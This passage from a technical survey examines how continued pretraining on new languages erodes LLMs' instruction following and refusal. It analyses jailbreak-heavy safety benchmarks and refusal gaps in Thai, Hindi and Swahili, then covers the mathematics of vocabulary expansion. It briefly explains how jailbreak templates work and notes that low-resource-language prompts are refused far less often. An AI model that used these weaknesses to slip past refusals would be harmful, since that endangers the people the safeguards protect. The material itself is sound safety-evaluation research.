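| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests in jailbreak templates | 88.3 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts | 86.7 | 78.8 |
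| XSTest | 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | | 93.1 | 85.5 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by telling it to play a character with no rules. Three of the six tests consist entirely of jailbreaks, and a fourth includes some, so more than half of the overall score depends on resisting them rather than on refusing plain requests.

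The combined score doesn't show whether OLMo 2 lost its refusals unevenly or became slightly more compliant everywhere, which would be quite different problems for someone deploying the model. The Tülu model's losses were uneven. Its average fell by 7.6 points during the later stages of post-training, about as much as OLMo 2 lost in the language experiments. Over half of that fall came from Do-Anything-Now alone, while refusal of the direct requests in HarmBench dropped by less than four points.

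#### Needless refusals

XSTest makes the average even harder to interpret because it also penalizes refusals of harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts. The model gets a point for each harmless prompt it answers and each harmful prompt it refuses.

Suppose a model refuses 190 of the harmful requests and answers 210 of the harmless ones, scoring 400 out of 450. After training on a new language, it refuses 170 harmful requests and answers 230 harmless ones. Its score is still 400, although it now complies with three times as many harmful requests. The score can also drop while the model refuses just as many harmful requests, if training makes it decline more harmless ones, perhaps because it no longer understands them well.

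The Tülu model's scores show this kind of offsetting, since its XSTest score rose by 2.9 points while the other five fell. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares eight model versions on several of the same tests, and the one with the highest HarmBench score, 99.7, came second to last on XSTest with 87.9. A model can also do well on XSTest without refusing much, as Ministral 8B did with a score of 85.6.

Harmless prompts carry at most 17.6% of the weight in the overall score, which limits how much they can distort it. Those in XSTest carry 9.3%, and those in WildJailbreakTest add 1.6% if the test pools all its prompts, or 8.3% if it averages the two groups. For harmless prompts alone to produce the 4.6-point gap between the Nepali and Igbo models, the rates at which the two models answer them would have to differ by at least 26 points. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference could account for part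 of the gap.

#### Damaged models and jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests may offer a better explanation. A typical jailbreak template is a long, demanding set of instructions that works only if the model follows them. A model that has become bad at following instructions might fail to play the character the template assigns, and so appear safer than a more capable model. This would produce a negative correlation between IFEval and safety even if training had damaged the tendency to refuse equally in every language.

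The original OLMo 2 models partly fit this idea. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the IFEval score rises from 72.3 at 7B to 82.6 at 13B and 85.6 at 32B, while the safety score falls from 93.3 to 89.7 and 85.9. But the 1B model scores lower than the 7B on both tests, and the models differ in many ways besides size.

Scores also depend on how the tests treat a reply that neither refuses nor helps. The tests use WildGuard, a classifier from Ai2, the institute that developed OLMo 2. WildGuard can detect both harmful replies and refusals. According to *Tulu 3*, the suite checks whether the model refused, so a rambling or half-Igbo reply to a bomb-making request should count as a failure. In *Olmo 3*, some of the same tests check whether WildGuard judges the reply safe, so the same reply would pass.

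Yamaguchi and colleagues used the Tülu 3 version of the software. If it scores replies as *Tulu 3* describes, garbled answers should have lowered the Igbo model's safety score. Failed jailbreaks can then explain the score only if the model refused when a jailbreak failed, or if the classifier mistook confused replies for refusals. Reading a few hundred replies would probably settle this.

#### Different scores for the same model

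The scores also depend on the evaluation setup. The developers of OLMo 2 reported safety scores of 93.3 and 89.7 for the original 7B and 13B models, while the language experiments measured 85.1 and 82.1. This difference of about eight points between scores for identical models is as large as the average loss from training the 13B model on a new language, and larger than the loss at 7B. The difference on IFEval is smaller, and part of it arises because the Tülu 3 recipe scores that test more leniently, but there is no similarly simple explanation for the safety difference.

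Published scores for other models also vary. *Tulu 3* reports an overall safety score of 85.5 for Tülu 3 8B, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 75.4. This doesn't invalidate comparisons within one study, where every model went through the same test, but it would be a mistake to compare an adapted model from one paper with an original model from another.

### One kind of damage or two

The simplest version of the shared-cause hypothesis is probably wrong for OLMo 2, unless the jailbreak tests are badly misleading. It holds that each language causes a different amount of the same damage, so the language that weakens instruction following most should also weaken refusal most. The 7B results show the opposite pattern, and the 13B results show no pattern.

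The results don't show that the two behaviors are independent either. All five 7B models got worse on both tests, including the Igbo model on safety and the Nepali model on IFEval. The comparison between sizes also favors a shared cause. The 13B model's scores fell more than the 7B's on both IFEval and safety, but less on MMLU, Belebele and GSM8K. Whatever made the larger model more vulnerable seems to have affected the behaviors added by post-training more than general ability, although this compares only two models.

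An intermediate explanation fits better. Training on 200 million tokens of any of these languages changes the weights enough to raise both L_follow and L_refuse, the separate losses for instruction following and refusal. The direction of the change depends on the language and determines which loss rises more. On this view, a developer can expect some damage to both behaviors but can't estimate the damage to one from the damage to the other. A model that has kept most of its IFEval score, as the Nepali one did relative to the rest, may have lost more of its refusals than a model whose IFEval score fell further.

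The averages don't fit the prediction, from Ji and colleagues' compression argument, that refusal should fade faster than instruction following. Measured by the count of failures, IFEval worsened more at both sizes. The short Igbo run is closer to the prediction, since the safety score had already dropped by nearly half its eventual loss when IFEval had dropped by a tenth of its own. The argument concerns small disturbances, so the short run tests it more fairly, but a difference of 1.6 points is weak support.

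### Refusal in the new language

Every prompt in the safety suite is in English, so the scores measure how an Igbo-trained model responds to English requests for help with a crime, while its intended users will mostly write in Igbo. This matters because Li and Lee's model became noticeably more toxic only with Chinese prompts.

The risk of harmful answers in Igbo could grow even if the model remained just as likely to refuse. Before adaptation, the 7B model scored 30.1% on Igbo reading comprehension, where guessing gives 25%, so it could hardly have given useful answers to harmful requests. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 39.6% and also improved the model's translations into Igbo. Post-training was overwhelmingly in English, and there had been no need to teach the model to refuse in a language it could barely read. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that adapted models may have safety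 weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss.

The researchers ran a limited check of instruction following in the new languages. A program checked whether the models' translations were in the right language, had the right number of sentences and ended with suitable punctuation. The models met these conditions more often when translating into English than out of it. The researchers attribute the difference to the raw training text, which offers only weak cues about format. The prompts asked for a translation but didn't mention punctuation, so failing the punctuation check is not quite the same as disobeying an instruction.

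A comparable check of refusal would need harmful requests in Igbo, people who read Igbo to judge the answers, and the original model's replies to the same requests.

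## What is known about Thai, Hindi and Swahili models

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on new languages as an experiment. Other developers have adapted open models to Thai, Hindi and Swahili for people to use. One of these models, SEA-LION v3, was trained on a thousand times as much text as Yamaguchi's. Its developers published instruction-following scores from before and after continued pretraining, but no refusal scores. The instruction-following scores fell sharply. Most of the other well-known models can't be used to study forgotten post-training, because they started from base models, which had no post-training to forget.

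### Starting checkpoints and realignment

A developer who starts from a base checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from before post-training, has no post-training to damage. If the finished model exceeds a word limit or answers a request for bomb-making instructions, it may never have learned to follow such limits or refuse such requests. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) observe in *Typhoon-S* that base models adapted to a national language often have good knowledge of the region but lag behind leading models in following instructions and using tools. This gap is not evidence of forgetting, because all base models lag in this way.

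A model that starts from an instruct checkpoint can lose some of its instruction following and refusal during continued pretraining, but realignment, the further round of post-training that usually comes before release, can hide the loss. The published change in a score combines both stages. A finished model that scores 3 points above the original might have lost 5 points during continued pretraining and gained 8 during realignment, or lost 60 and gained 63. Measuring the loss requires testing the model between the two stages.

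SEA-LION is a family of Southeast Asian models from AI Singapore. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a recent successor. Typhoon is a family of Thai models from the company SCB 10X, described in *Typhoon* (Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues, 2023) and *Typhoon 2* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2024). The developers post-trained every model in the table after continued pretraining on the new text.

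| Model | Starting checkpoint | New text | English share | Vocabulary | English IFEval before and after the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 (Llama) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 200 billion tokens | 25% | no additions reported | 77.0, then 16.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 (Gemma) | Gemma 2 9B, base or instruct unclear | 200 billion tokens | 25% | no additions reported | 20.4 or 74.4, then 30.1 |
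| SEA-LION v4.8 (30B) | Nemotron 3 Nano base | 150 billion tokens | not given | unchanged | no post-training to lose |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) | Nemotron 3 Super, base or instruct unclear | 33.5 billion tokens | not given | unchanged | headline scores compare finished models only |
| Typhoon 1 | Mistral 7B base | about 5 billion Thai tokens, plus English | 50% | Thai tokens added | no post-training to lose |
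| Typhoon 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base | a sample from 17 billion Thai tokens, plus English | 50% | unchanged | no post-training to lose |

Only the Llama version of SEA-LION v3 combines a clear instruct start with a test between the two stages.

### SEA-LION v3 after 200 billion tokens

Ng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mixture of 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code. They chose these proportions after small trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. Thai was one of ten languages in the Southeast Asian part, which also included Chinese. The learning rate peaked at 10⁻⁵, a third of the rate Li and Lee used, and ended at a hundredth of that peak.

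An appendix to the paper gives the model's scores before any realignment. The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between the base and instruct models remained, as it does for Li and Lee's model.

| Test | Base model | Instruct model | After continued pretraining | Post-training effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, English | 12.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 6% |
| Instruction following, Indonesian | 16.2 | 77.1 | 25.7 | 16% |
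| Instruction following, Vietnamese | 19.1 | 75.2 | 32.4 | 24% |
| Instruction following, Thai | 9.0 | 63.0 | 23.0 | 26% |
| Competition math, English | 5.1 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, English | 25.0 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 60% |

SEA-LION's IFEval score fell almost to the level of Meta's base model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models still averaged 45.6 after training on 200 million tokens. SEA-LION's far longer training may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models, languages and learning rates. Knowledge again declined much less than instruction following, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, falling by less than two points.

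The Thai loss is also large, at 40 points, and well outside the likely sampling error. All the Thai scores are whole numbers, which suggests a test of about a hundred prompts and a sampling error of eight or nine points either way.

The slightly higher scores that remain in the Southeast Asian languages are harder to interpret. The model may have kept some of its instruction-following ability in these languages, or it may have gained some by learning to read the instructions better. The Thai score of 23 fits either explanation, because the same training improved the model's Thai.

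Ng and colleagues acknowledge that continued pretraining "eroded the instruction following capabilities" of the model. But they also conclude that the English text, a quarter of the mixture, helped limit forgetting, because the new models performed about as well as the base models on six English benchmarks. A comparison with base models can't show whether post-training was lost. The Llama version averaged 16.6 on the six benchmarks, down from 27.9 for the instruct model, and IFEval accounts for about nine tenths of the net fall. The English text may have protected knowledge, but it did not preserve instruction following.

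The paper also contains an error that hides the size of the loss. According to the text, the first round of instruction tuning raised the Llama model's IFEval score by 3.86 points, but the tables show a rise of 46.3 points, from 16.56 to 62.89. The text apparently reports the wrong comparison, since 3.86 is exactly the gap between Meta's base model and the model after continued pretraining. The 9.72 points given for the Gemma version are also the gap between the base and continued-pretrained models. A reader who skipped the appendix could conclude that there had been little to restore.

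#### Whether the prompts were comparable

The 60-point fall may overstate the damage. Researchers usually test base models without a chat template and instruct models with one, and Ng and colleagues don't say how they tested the model in between. They list it with the base models in the appendix, while the instruct models appear in the main results. If they tested it without the template, part of the fall could come from that omission. Lyu and colleagues found that the template matters a great deal for refusal in Llama 2 Chat.

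There is some reason to doubt the Tamil scores. On tests of language understanding, reasoning and writing, Meta's base model scored 38.9 in Tamil and its instruct model only 15.4. Post-training could have lowered the score that much, for instance by making the model answer in a form the test didn't accept. The gap may instead exist because the base model received worked examples in its prompt and the instruct model did not.

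A template problem probably doesn't explain the whole drop. After the first round of realignment, with 9.5 million instruction pairs, the model scored 62.9 on English IFEval, still 14 points below the original. If the wrong prompt had merely hidden an intact ability, that much training should have brought the score all the way back. But the pairs centered on reasoning, math and code, and might themselves have lowered the score. Running Meta's instruct model without its template, and the continued-pretrained model with it, would settle the question with little compute.

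#### The uncertain start of the Gemma version

The Gemma version's starting checkpoint matters, but it is unclear which one was used. Ng and colleagues call it "Gemma-2-9B", Google's name for the base model, but also write that their continued-pretrained models came from instruct models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, describes both versions as starting from instruct models, but it is not reliable evidence because it misidentifies the Llama model as Llama 2.

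After continued pretraining, the Gemma version scored 30.1 on English IFEval and 27 on Thai instruction following. If it started from the instruct model, English fell from 74.4 and Thai from 71, and only 18% of the English gain from post-training remained. If it started from the base model, English rose from 20.4 and Thai from 10. That would mean raw text can improve instruction following without any post-training, and the small gain that remained in the Llama version might not come from Meta's post-training either.

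### What realignment restored

Ng and colleagues then put the Llama version through two rounds of instruction tuning, one round of preference tuning and several merges with the weights of other models. The scores at each stage show how thoroughly realignment can hide a loss. The MT-Bench scores are from a Thai version of the benchmark, graded out of 100.

| Stage | IFEval, English | Instruction following, Thai | MT-Bench, Thai |
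|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 77.0 | 63 | 54.3 |
| After continued pretraining | 16.6 | 23 | not reported |
| After 9.5 million pairs, mostly English | 62.9 | 59 | 46.5 |
| After 7.3 million pairs, mostly Southeast Asian | 78.8 | 67 | 47.0 |
| After two merges | 82.6 | 78 | 58.9 |
| After preference tuning | 75.8 | 68 | 64.9 |
| Final merge | 80.4 | 76 | 65.1 |

The finished model scores 3.3 points higher than the original on English IFEval and 13 points higher in Thai. Comparing only these two models would suggest that learning Southeast Asian languages did not weaken instruction following.

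The recovery was also uneven. After the second round of instruction tuning, English IFEval had passed its original level, but Thai conversation was still seven points below its own. Indonesian and Vietnamese conversation scores also lagged. Apparently, the ability to follow checkable instructions and the quality of open-ended answers don't always recover together, just as they didn't decline together in OLMo 2's short Igbo run. Preference tuning then improved Thai conversation by six points but lowered Thai instruction following by ten.

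A developer can't assume that refusal followed either of these scores, because several parts of the recipe could have affected it in different directions. The merges brought back weights from Meta's original instruct model, which might have restored some refusals. Two other instruct models, from Google and Alibaba, generated about five million of the instruction pairs, and their answers may or may not have included refusals. Ng and colleagues write that preference tuning made the replies longer, more helpful and more "sensitive", but they give no refusal rate for the original model, the finished one or any stage in between.

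The repair also required 16.8 million instruction pairs, including synthetic ones in Southeast Asian languages, and about a thousand GPU hours, resources that many language projects lack. A group that has only raw text would get results like those in the second row of the table.

#### The newer SEA-LION models

The September 2026 version of SEA-LION is much more capable but provides less evidence about forgetting. Its 30-billion-parameter model starts from a base checkpoint of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The starting point of the 120-billion-parameter model is unclear, since *SEA-LION-v4.8* names the base checkpoint in one place and gives a name without "base" in others.

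AI Singapore also used different training text, replacing ordinary web text with question answering, worked reasoning, code and translated sentence pairs. Continued pretraining therefore already included many instructions and answers. The developers skipped the usual final reduction of the learning rate to keep the weights easy to change in the next stage. That stage combined supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the student's own output token by token.

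On SEA-HELM, a collection of Southeast Asian tests, the finished 30B model scored 51.6, compared with 46.1 for Nvidia's own model. The 120B model scored 63.4, compared with 49.3. These scores can help someone choose a Thai assistant, but because the models in each pair went through separate post-training, the scores don't measure how continued pretraining changes an existing assistant.

### Typhoon and its successors

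The Typhoon models were built from base models from the beginning. For the first version, Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues combined Mistral 7B's tokenizer with a new 5,000-token Thai one and trained the model on equal parts Thai and English, including the English to help preserve Mistral's knowledge of the language. They then tuned the model on Thai instructions, many of them translated from English.

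The finished Typhoon model was tested on Sea-bench, among other benchmarks. Some of Sea-bench's 100 Thai prompts are about safety, but a language model judged whether Typhoon's replies were better than another model's, so the result is a win rate, not a refusal rate. There is also no earlier instruct version of Typhoon to compare it with.

The 8B version of Typhoon 2 and the Llama version of SEA-LION v3 look more comparable because both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but SCB 10X started with Meta's base model and AI Singapore started with Meta's instruct model. On IFEval, the finished Typhoon model scored 76.4 in English and 72.6 in Thai, compared with 77.6 and 58.0 for Meta's instruct model.

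The finished Typhoon model scored about one point below Meta's model in English and 15 points above it in Thai, but these differences don't measure what Typhoon lost or gained from the Thai text. It had never been through Meta's post-training, so it had no instruction following to lose at that stage, and it learned to follow instructions afterward from SCB 10X's own data. SEA-LION v3 also finished close to Meta's score, but only after losing nearly all of it earlier in training. A model's final score therefore doesn't show how much it forgot along the way.

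Typhoon 2 also shows how strongly final scores depend on the last stage of training. When Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on general instructions alone, it scored 39.1 on GSM8K, the grade-school math test. When they added math and code examples, it scored 81.0. The continued pretraining was the same in both cases, so the 42-point difference came from the fine-tuning data. The lower score alone would not be enough to conclude that the Thai text had weakened the model's arithmetic.

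The 70B version is even harder to interpret because SCB 10X merged it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so some of its behavior comes directly from Meta's post-training.

Typhoon's developers worked on safety in a separate model, Typhoon2-Safety, a small classifier that screens prompts and replies in Thai and English. Its training data cover general harms and subjects sensitive in Thailand, such as the monarchy, gambling and cannabis policy. A service could use the classifier to block harmful replies even if Typhoon itself never refused, so the classifier's accuracy does not measure refusals in the main model.

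The 2026 *Typhoon-S* project also starts from base models but concentrates on post-training. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai turned two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and the Thai-adapted ThaiLLM 8B, into assistants by training them on 340,000 examples, 40,000 of them for Thai, and then distilling from a stronger model. They tested the assistants on chat, instruction following, knowledge, math, code and tool use, but not on refusal.

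In a separate experiment, they added a next-token loss on text to reinforcement learning, so that the model could learn Thai legal knowledge while it practiced tasks. They report that Thai legal reasoning improved and general capabilities were preserved. Because both kinds of training happened together, it is hard to tell from this experiment what raw text does alone. The result suggests that developers don't always have to teach knowledge first and repair behavior afterward.

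### The main Hindi and Swahili models

The best-known Hindi models were also built from base models. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, built OpenHathi on the base version of Llama 2 7B, and the research group AI4Bharat then tuned OpenHathi on Hindi instructions to make Airavata. Nanda started from the base version of Llama 3 8B.

The situation is similar for Swahili. Lugha-Llama, which covers Swahili and other African languages, started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The nonprofit Jacaranda Health trained UlizaLlama on Swahili text and then tuned it on instructions, so any loss caused by the first step might not show up in the finished model's scores.

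These models therefore provide no before-and-after refusal figure for an instruct model that learned Hindi or Swahili from raw text, and the Thai results include no refusal figure either. Using the Thai results to estimate the effect on instruction following in Hindi or Swahili would also be unreliable, because the effects on OLMo 2 differed so much between Nepali and Igbo.

### The refusal rate before adaptation

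A refusal rate in Thai, Hindi or Swahili is hard to interpret without the unadapted model's rate in the same language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured these baseline rates for three widely used instruct models. They took 572 harmful and 500 harmless English prompts and used machine translations of them in 22 other languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused.

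| Language | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Thai | 81.5% | 92.8% | 71.3% |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |

All three models refused less often in the other languages than in English, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Gemma refused most harmful requests even in Swahili, whereas Qwen failed to refuse more than three quarters of them. A fair baseline therefore has to come from the model that the developer adapted, not from another model tested in the same language.

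Suppose a developer continues pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Swahili text, and the resulting model refuses 35% of these harmful prompts in Swahili. That is 58 points below the original model's English rate but less than four points below its Swahili rate, a difference chance could easily produce with 572 prompts. The training may therefore not have weakened refusal in Swahili at all. If a Thai version also refused 35% in Thai, that would be 36 points below the original model's Thai rate, which is far too large a drop to be chance and would mean serious damage.

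In this test, SEA-LION v3's starting model refused 71.3% of the harmful prompts in Thai and 92.7% in English. These figures provide a baseline, but results from the same test after continued pretraining and again after realignment are missing.

#### What could distort the comparison

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably makes the low refusal rates look somewhat too high. Aziz and colleagues checked its labels against human labels on 600 replies in the six lowest-resource languages, including Swahili. It counted 146 refusals, while the human annotators counted 127. Its labels matched the annotators' on 92.5% of replies, but most of its errors were replies it wrongly counted as refusals. Continued pretraining could change the size of this error, because a model that has learned more Swahili may produce fewer of the confused replies that are hardest to classify.

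A developer should also test harmless requests, since an adapted model might refuse more of everything. The unadapted models rarely refused harmless requests, and none refused more than 3.4% of them in Thai or Hindi. The highest rate in Swahili was Qwen's 9.0%, so Qwen was even worse at telling harmful from harmless requests in Swahili than its low refusal rate on harmful ones suggests.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the language. Aziz and colleagues also tested the unadapted Llama model on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three related languages, and it refused only 16.2% of them. Some of these prompts involve misinformation, privacy violations and local religious or ethnic tensions, and are less obviously harmful than a request for a weapon. Translated English prompts may similarly miss much of what Thai developers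 consider harmful, such as the subjects in Typhoon2-Safety's training data.

Sampling settings need to match as well. Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues checked how often Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replied to Thai prompts mainly in Thai and without characters from other languages. It did so 93% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, which favors more probable tokens, but only 11.2% of the time at 1.0. Typhoon 2 did so about 98% of the time at both settings. A refusal test at the higher temperature would compare mostly mixed-language replies from the original model with Thai replies from the adapted one. Aziz and colleagues avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable token.

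Training on a new language might raise a model's refusal rate in that language. Aziz and colleagues found that, in their three models, internal activity separated harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. A model that learned more Swahili might connect that distinction more reliably to the refusal behavior it shows in English. But the same training might also weaken that behavior, and if the two effects were similar in size, the Swahili refusal rate could stay the same. Testing the model in both English and Swahili, before and after training, would help separate the two effects.

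## How new tokens are added and how they disturb a trained model

OLMo 2 learned Nepali and Igbo with its original vocabulary. Many developers, however, add tokens for the new language, which makes the model faster and cheaper to use in that language. The added tokens change the model's predictions before any training on the new language begins. They also give its inner layers input vectors unlike any those layers have processed before.

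### Why some languages take more tokens

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm that starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. When most of the training text is English, common English words end up as single tokens, while words in other scripts stay split into pieces. Many scripts also start with more bytes per character, such as three for a Chinese character compared with one for an English letter.

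*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3's tokenizer to compare translations of the same passages in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, took about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts had similar numbers of characters. Hindi took more than four times as many as English. A language's script predicted its token count better than the amount of data available in it. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, took more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't.

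A language model runs once for every token it writes, so extra tokens make generation slower and more expensive. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) report that Amharic takes 3.48 times more inference steps with Qwen2.5's original vocabulary. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) describe how Liquid AI doubled the vocabulary of an eight-billion-parameter model to about 128,000 tokens. Thai text then took a quarter as many tokens as before, and Hindi about 42% as many. The larger output head made each step 7% to 9% slower, but the researchers estimate that the model still writes Hindi more than twice as fast as before. It writes English up to 9% more slowly.

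### Expanding the vocabulary

Yamaguchi and colleagues follow the standard procedure for vocabulary expansion:

1. Train an auxiliary tokenizer on text in the target language, using the same algorithm as the model's own tokenizer.
2. Pick the most frequent tokens that the model's vocabulary lacks, often 10,000 of them, and add them to it.
3. Enlarge the embedding matrix and the output head by one row for each new token.
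4. Initialize the new rows, which means giving them starting values.
5. Continue pretraining on text in the target language.

In Llama 2 7B, each token has a row of 4,096 numbers in both the input embedding table and the output table, so 10,000 new tokens add about 82 million weights, a little over 1% of the model.

The figure of 10,000 comes from *Exploring Design Choices for Building Language-Specific LLMs* (Tejaswi, Gupta and Choi, 2024). About 10,000 added tokens brought the tokenized length of text in languages such as Hindi and Tamil close to that of English, and further additions helped less and less. A larger vocabulary also needs more training text. With 100,000 Hindi documents, Llama 2 7B translated no better with 50,000 new tokens than with 10,000, but with 200,000 documents it did slightly better with 50,000. One reason, according to *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary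 of LLMs* (2024), a study of adaptation with only 0.01 GB of text, is that new tokens make the same corpus shorter, so the model gets fewer updates from it.

Smith and colleagues instead built their tokenizer by extending the old tokenizer's list of merges with new ones learned from multilingual text. Nearly all the old tokens survived, and every new token splits exactly into old ones. A separately trained tokenizer doesn't guarantee that split, but developers can still run the old tokenizer on a new token's text to find old tokens that spell it.

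### Mean initialization

The pieces matter because the most common way to initialize a new token is to average their vectors. If the old tokenizer spelled the new token with n pieces, its starting vectors are:

e_new = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n  
o_new = (o₁ + … + oₙ) / n

Here e stands for a row of the embedding matrix and o for the corresponding vector in the output head.

*Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Hewitt, 2021) gives the example of "Frodo", which GPT-2 splits into "F", "ro" and "do". Suppose each input vector had only two numbers, and the vectors for the three pieces were (0.6, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.3, −0.3). A new token for "Frodo" would start at their average, (0.3, 0.2). This vector's length is 0.36, shorter than any of the three, because averaging partly cancels vectors that point in different directions. Averaging also ignores order, so two words made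 of the same pieces in a different order would start with the same vector.

In the output head, the new token's score is the average of its pieces' scores. Suppose that, at a point where "Frodo" fits, "F" scores 9, "ro" scores 3 and "do" scores 0. The new token then scores 4, which makes it about 150 times less likely than "F". The average is low because "ro" and "do" are likely only after "F". The model will therefore tend to keep writing the word in pieces, even though the tokenizer now encodes "Frodo" as a single token in the input.

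*Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), a study of Amharic and Tigrinya, uses "mean initialization" for giving every new token the average of all the old tokens' vectors. All the new tokens therefore start at the same point, regardless of spelling. The name can be misleading, and "vocabulary average" is clearer.

### How new tokens take probability from old ones

At each step, the model computes a score s for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

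p(w) = exp(s_w) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Every new token adds a term to the softmax denominator Z, which lowers the probability of all the old tokens. If a new token's output vector is all zeros, its score is always 0 and it adds exp(0) = 1 to Z. Ten thousand such tokens add 10,000, which lowers the old tokens' probabilities more if Z was small before the expansion.

| Old denominator | Share of probability taken by 10,000 new tokens |
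|---|---|
| e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) | 0.1% |
| e¹² (about 162,755) | 5.8% |
| e⁸ (about 2,981) | 77% |
| e⁰ (1) | 99.99% |

Even 5.8% is a lot when a model samples from these probabilities. A 20-token sentence would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one stray new token. About one reply in 17 would start with one, which could weaken refusal in a model whose refusals depend on opening words such as "I cannot". If the model instead always picked the highest-scoring token, the new tokens would not change its first choice in the e¹² case, because at least one of the 32,000 old tokens must score above zero.

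Ordinary pretraining doesn't fix the size of Z, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hewitt found that the scores in the small version of GPT-2 were often large and negative, so Z was close to zero. Adding just three names from *The Lord of the Rings*, with small random vectors, made the model continue a sentence about why dogs are great with "Aragorn" over and over and one "Frodo". The large version of GPT-2 didn't have this problem.

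Hewitt recommended the vocabulary average, which limits the damage whatever the size of Z. Each new token then adds a term of at most Z/n, where n is the number of old tokens. Together, 10,000 new tokens can receive at most 24% of the probability in Llama 2, which has 32,000 old tokens, and 6% in Qwen2.5, which has about 152,000. The actual share is usually much smaller, because when scores vary widely, the exponential of their average is far below the average of their exponentials. In the "Frodo" example, the scores 9, 3 and 0 average 4, and exp(4) is about 55, while the exponentials of the three scores average about 2,700.

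Mundra, Kishore and colleagues proved a related result that also covers mean initialization in *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* (2024). If a new output vector is a weighted average of old ones, with no negative weights, its score can't exceed the highest old score. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token will therefore give the same answer as before, barring ties. But the guarantee doesn't cover sampling, and it applies only while the text so far contains only old tokens.

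That second condition is easy to break, even in English. Smith and colleagues used mean initialization, yet their model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9 immediately after the expansion, and its score on code fell from 30.9 to 20.8. Their new tokenizer encodes English and code slightly more compactly than the old one, so some new tokens must appear in both. The drop may therefore come mainly from new tokens in the input rather than from the extra terms in the denominator.

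### Why the inner layers have to adjust

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the model assembles the word's meaning in the layers above the embedding matrix. Mehta and colleagues traced this process by copying a layer's internal vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then checking which word came out. For the name "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", they recovered "Lay" after the first layer and the full name after the fifth. They saw the same gradual merging in several languages.

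When a word gets its own token, the model's layers no longer build its meaning from several pieces. They receive a single vector, and with mean initialization that vector is an average they have never processed. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of these pieces carries much of the word's meaning, so averaging their vectors can't supply it. The model stores that knowledge largely in the weights of its inner layers, and a method that uses only the embedding matrix ignores those weights.

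Training can fix the mismatch by adjusting the new vectors, the layers, or both. Liquid AI trained the model in stages, because training everything at once had damaged parts that already worked. It first trained only the new vectors, on 600 billion tokens, and recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 points lost. It then trained the whole model on another 400 billion tokens, and the average score rose to 48.3, above where it had started. Smith and colleagues caution that the gain over the starting score may come from the extra training itself.

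Their most striking result came from a variation on the first stage in which they trained every row of the embedding matrix, including the old ones, while the inner layers stayed frozen.

| Test | Only new rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| MATH500 (written solutions) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval+ (written programs) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Outputs without repetitive loops | 92% | 19% |

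As with Llama 2 after its Chinese training, the model kept its knowledge but repeated itself when generating text. Smith and colleagues think the old tokens' embedding rows drifted away from the values the frozen layers were trained with. Their model uses a single table for both the embedding matrix and the output head, so any drift affected both input and output. They didn't test on IFEval because they started from a base model, but the result should concern anyone expanding an instruct model's vocabulary, because the chat template's special tokens also have old rows that could drift.

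The text used to train the inner layers also mattered. When Smith and colleagues ran the second stage on mostly English text, the model's score on MATH500, an English test, fell to 27.0, compared with 61.8 for a balanced multilingual mixture. Continued training in the language a model knows best apparently does not guarantee that it will adapt to new tokens without damage.

### Comparing ways to initialize

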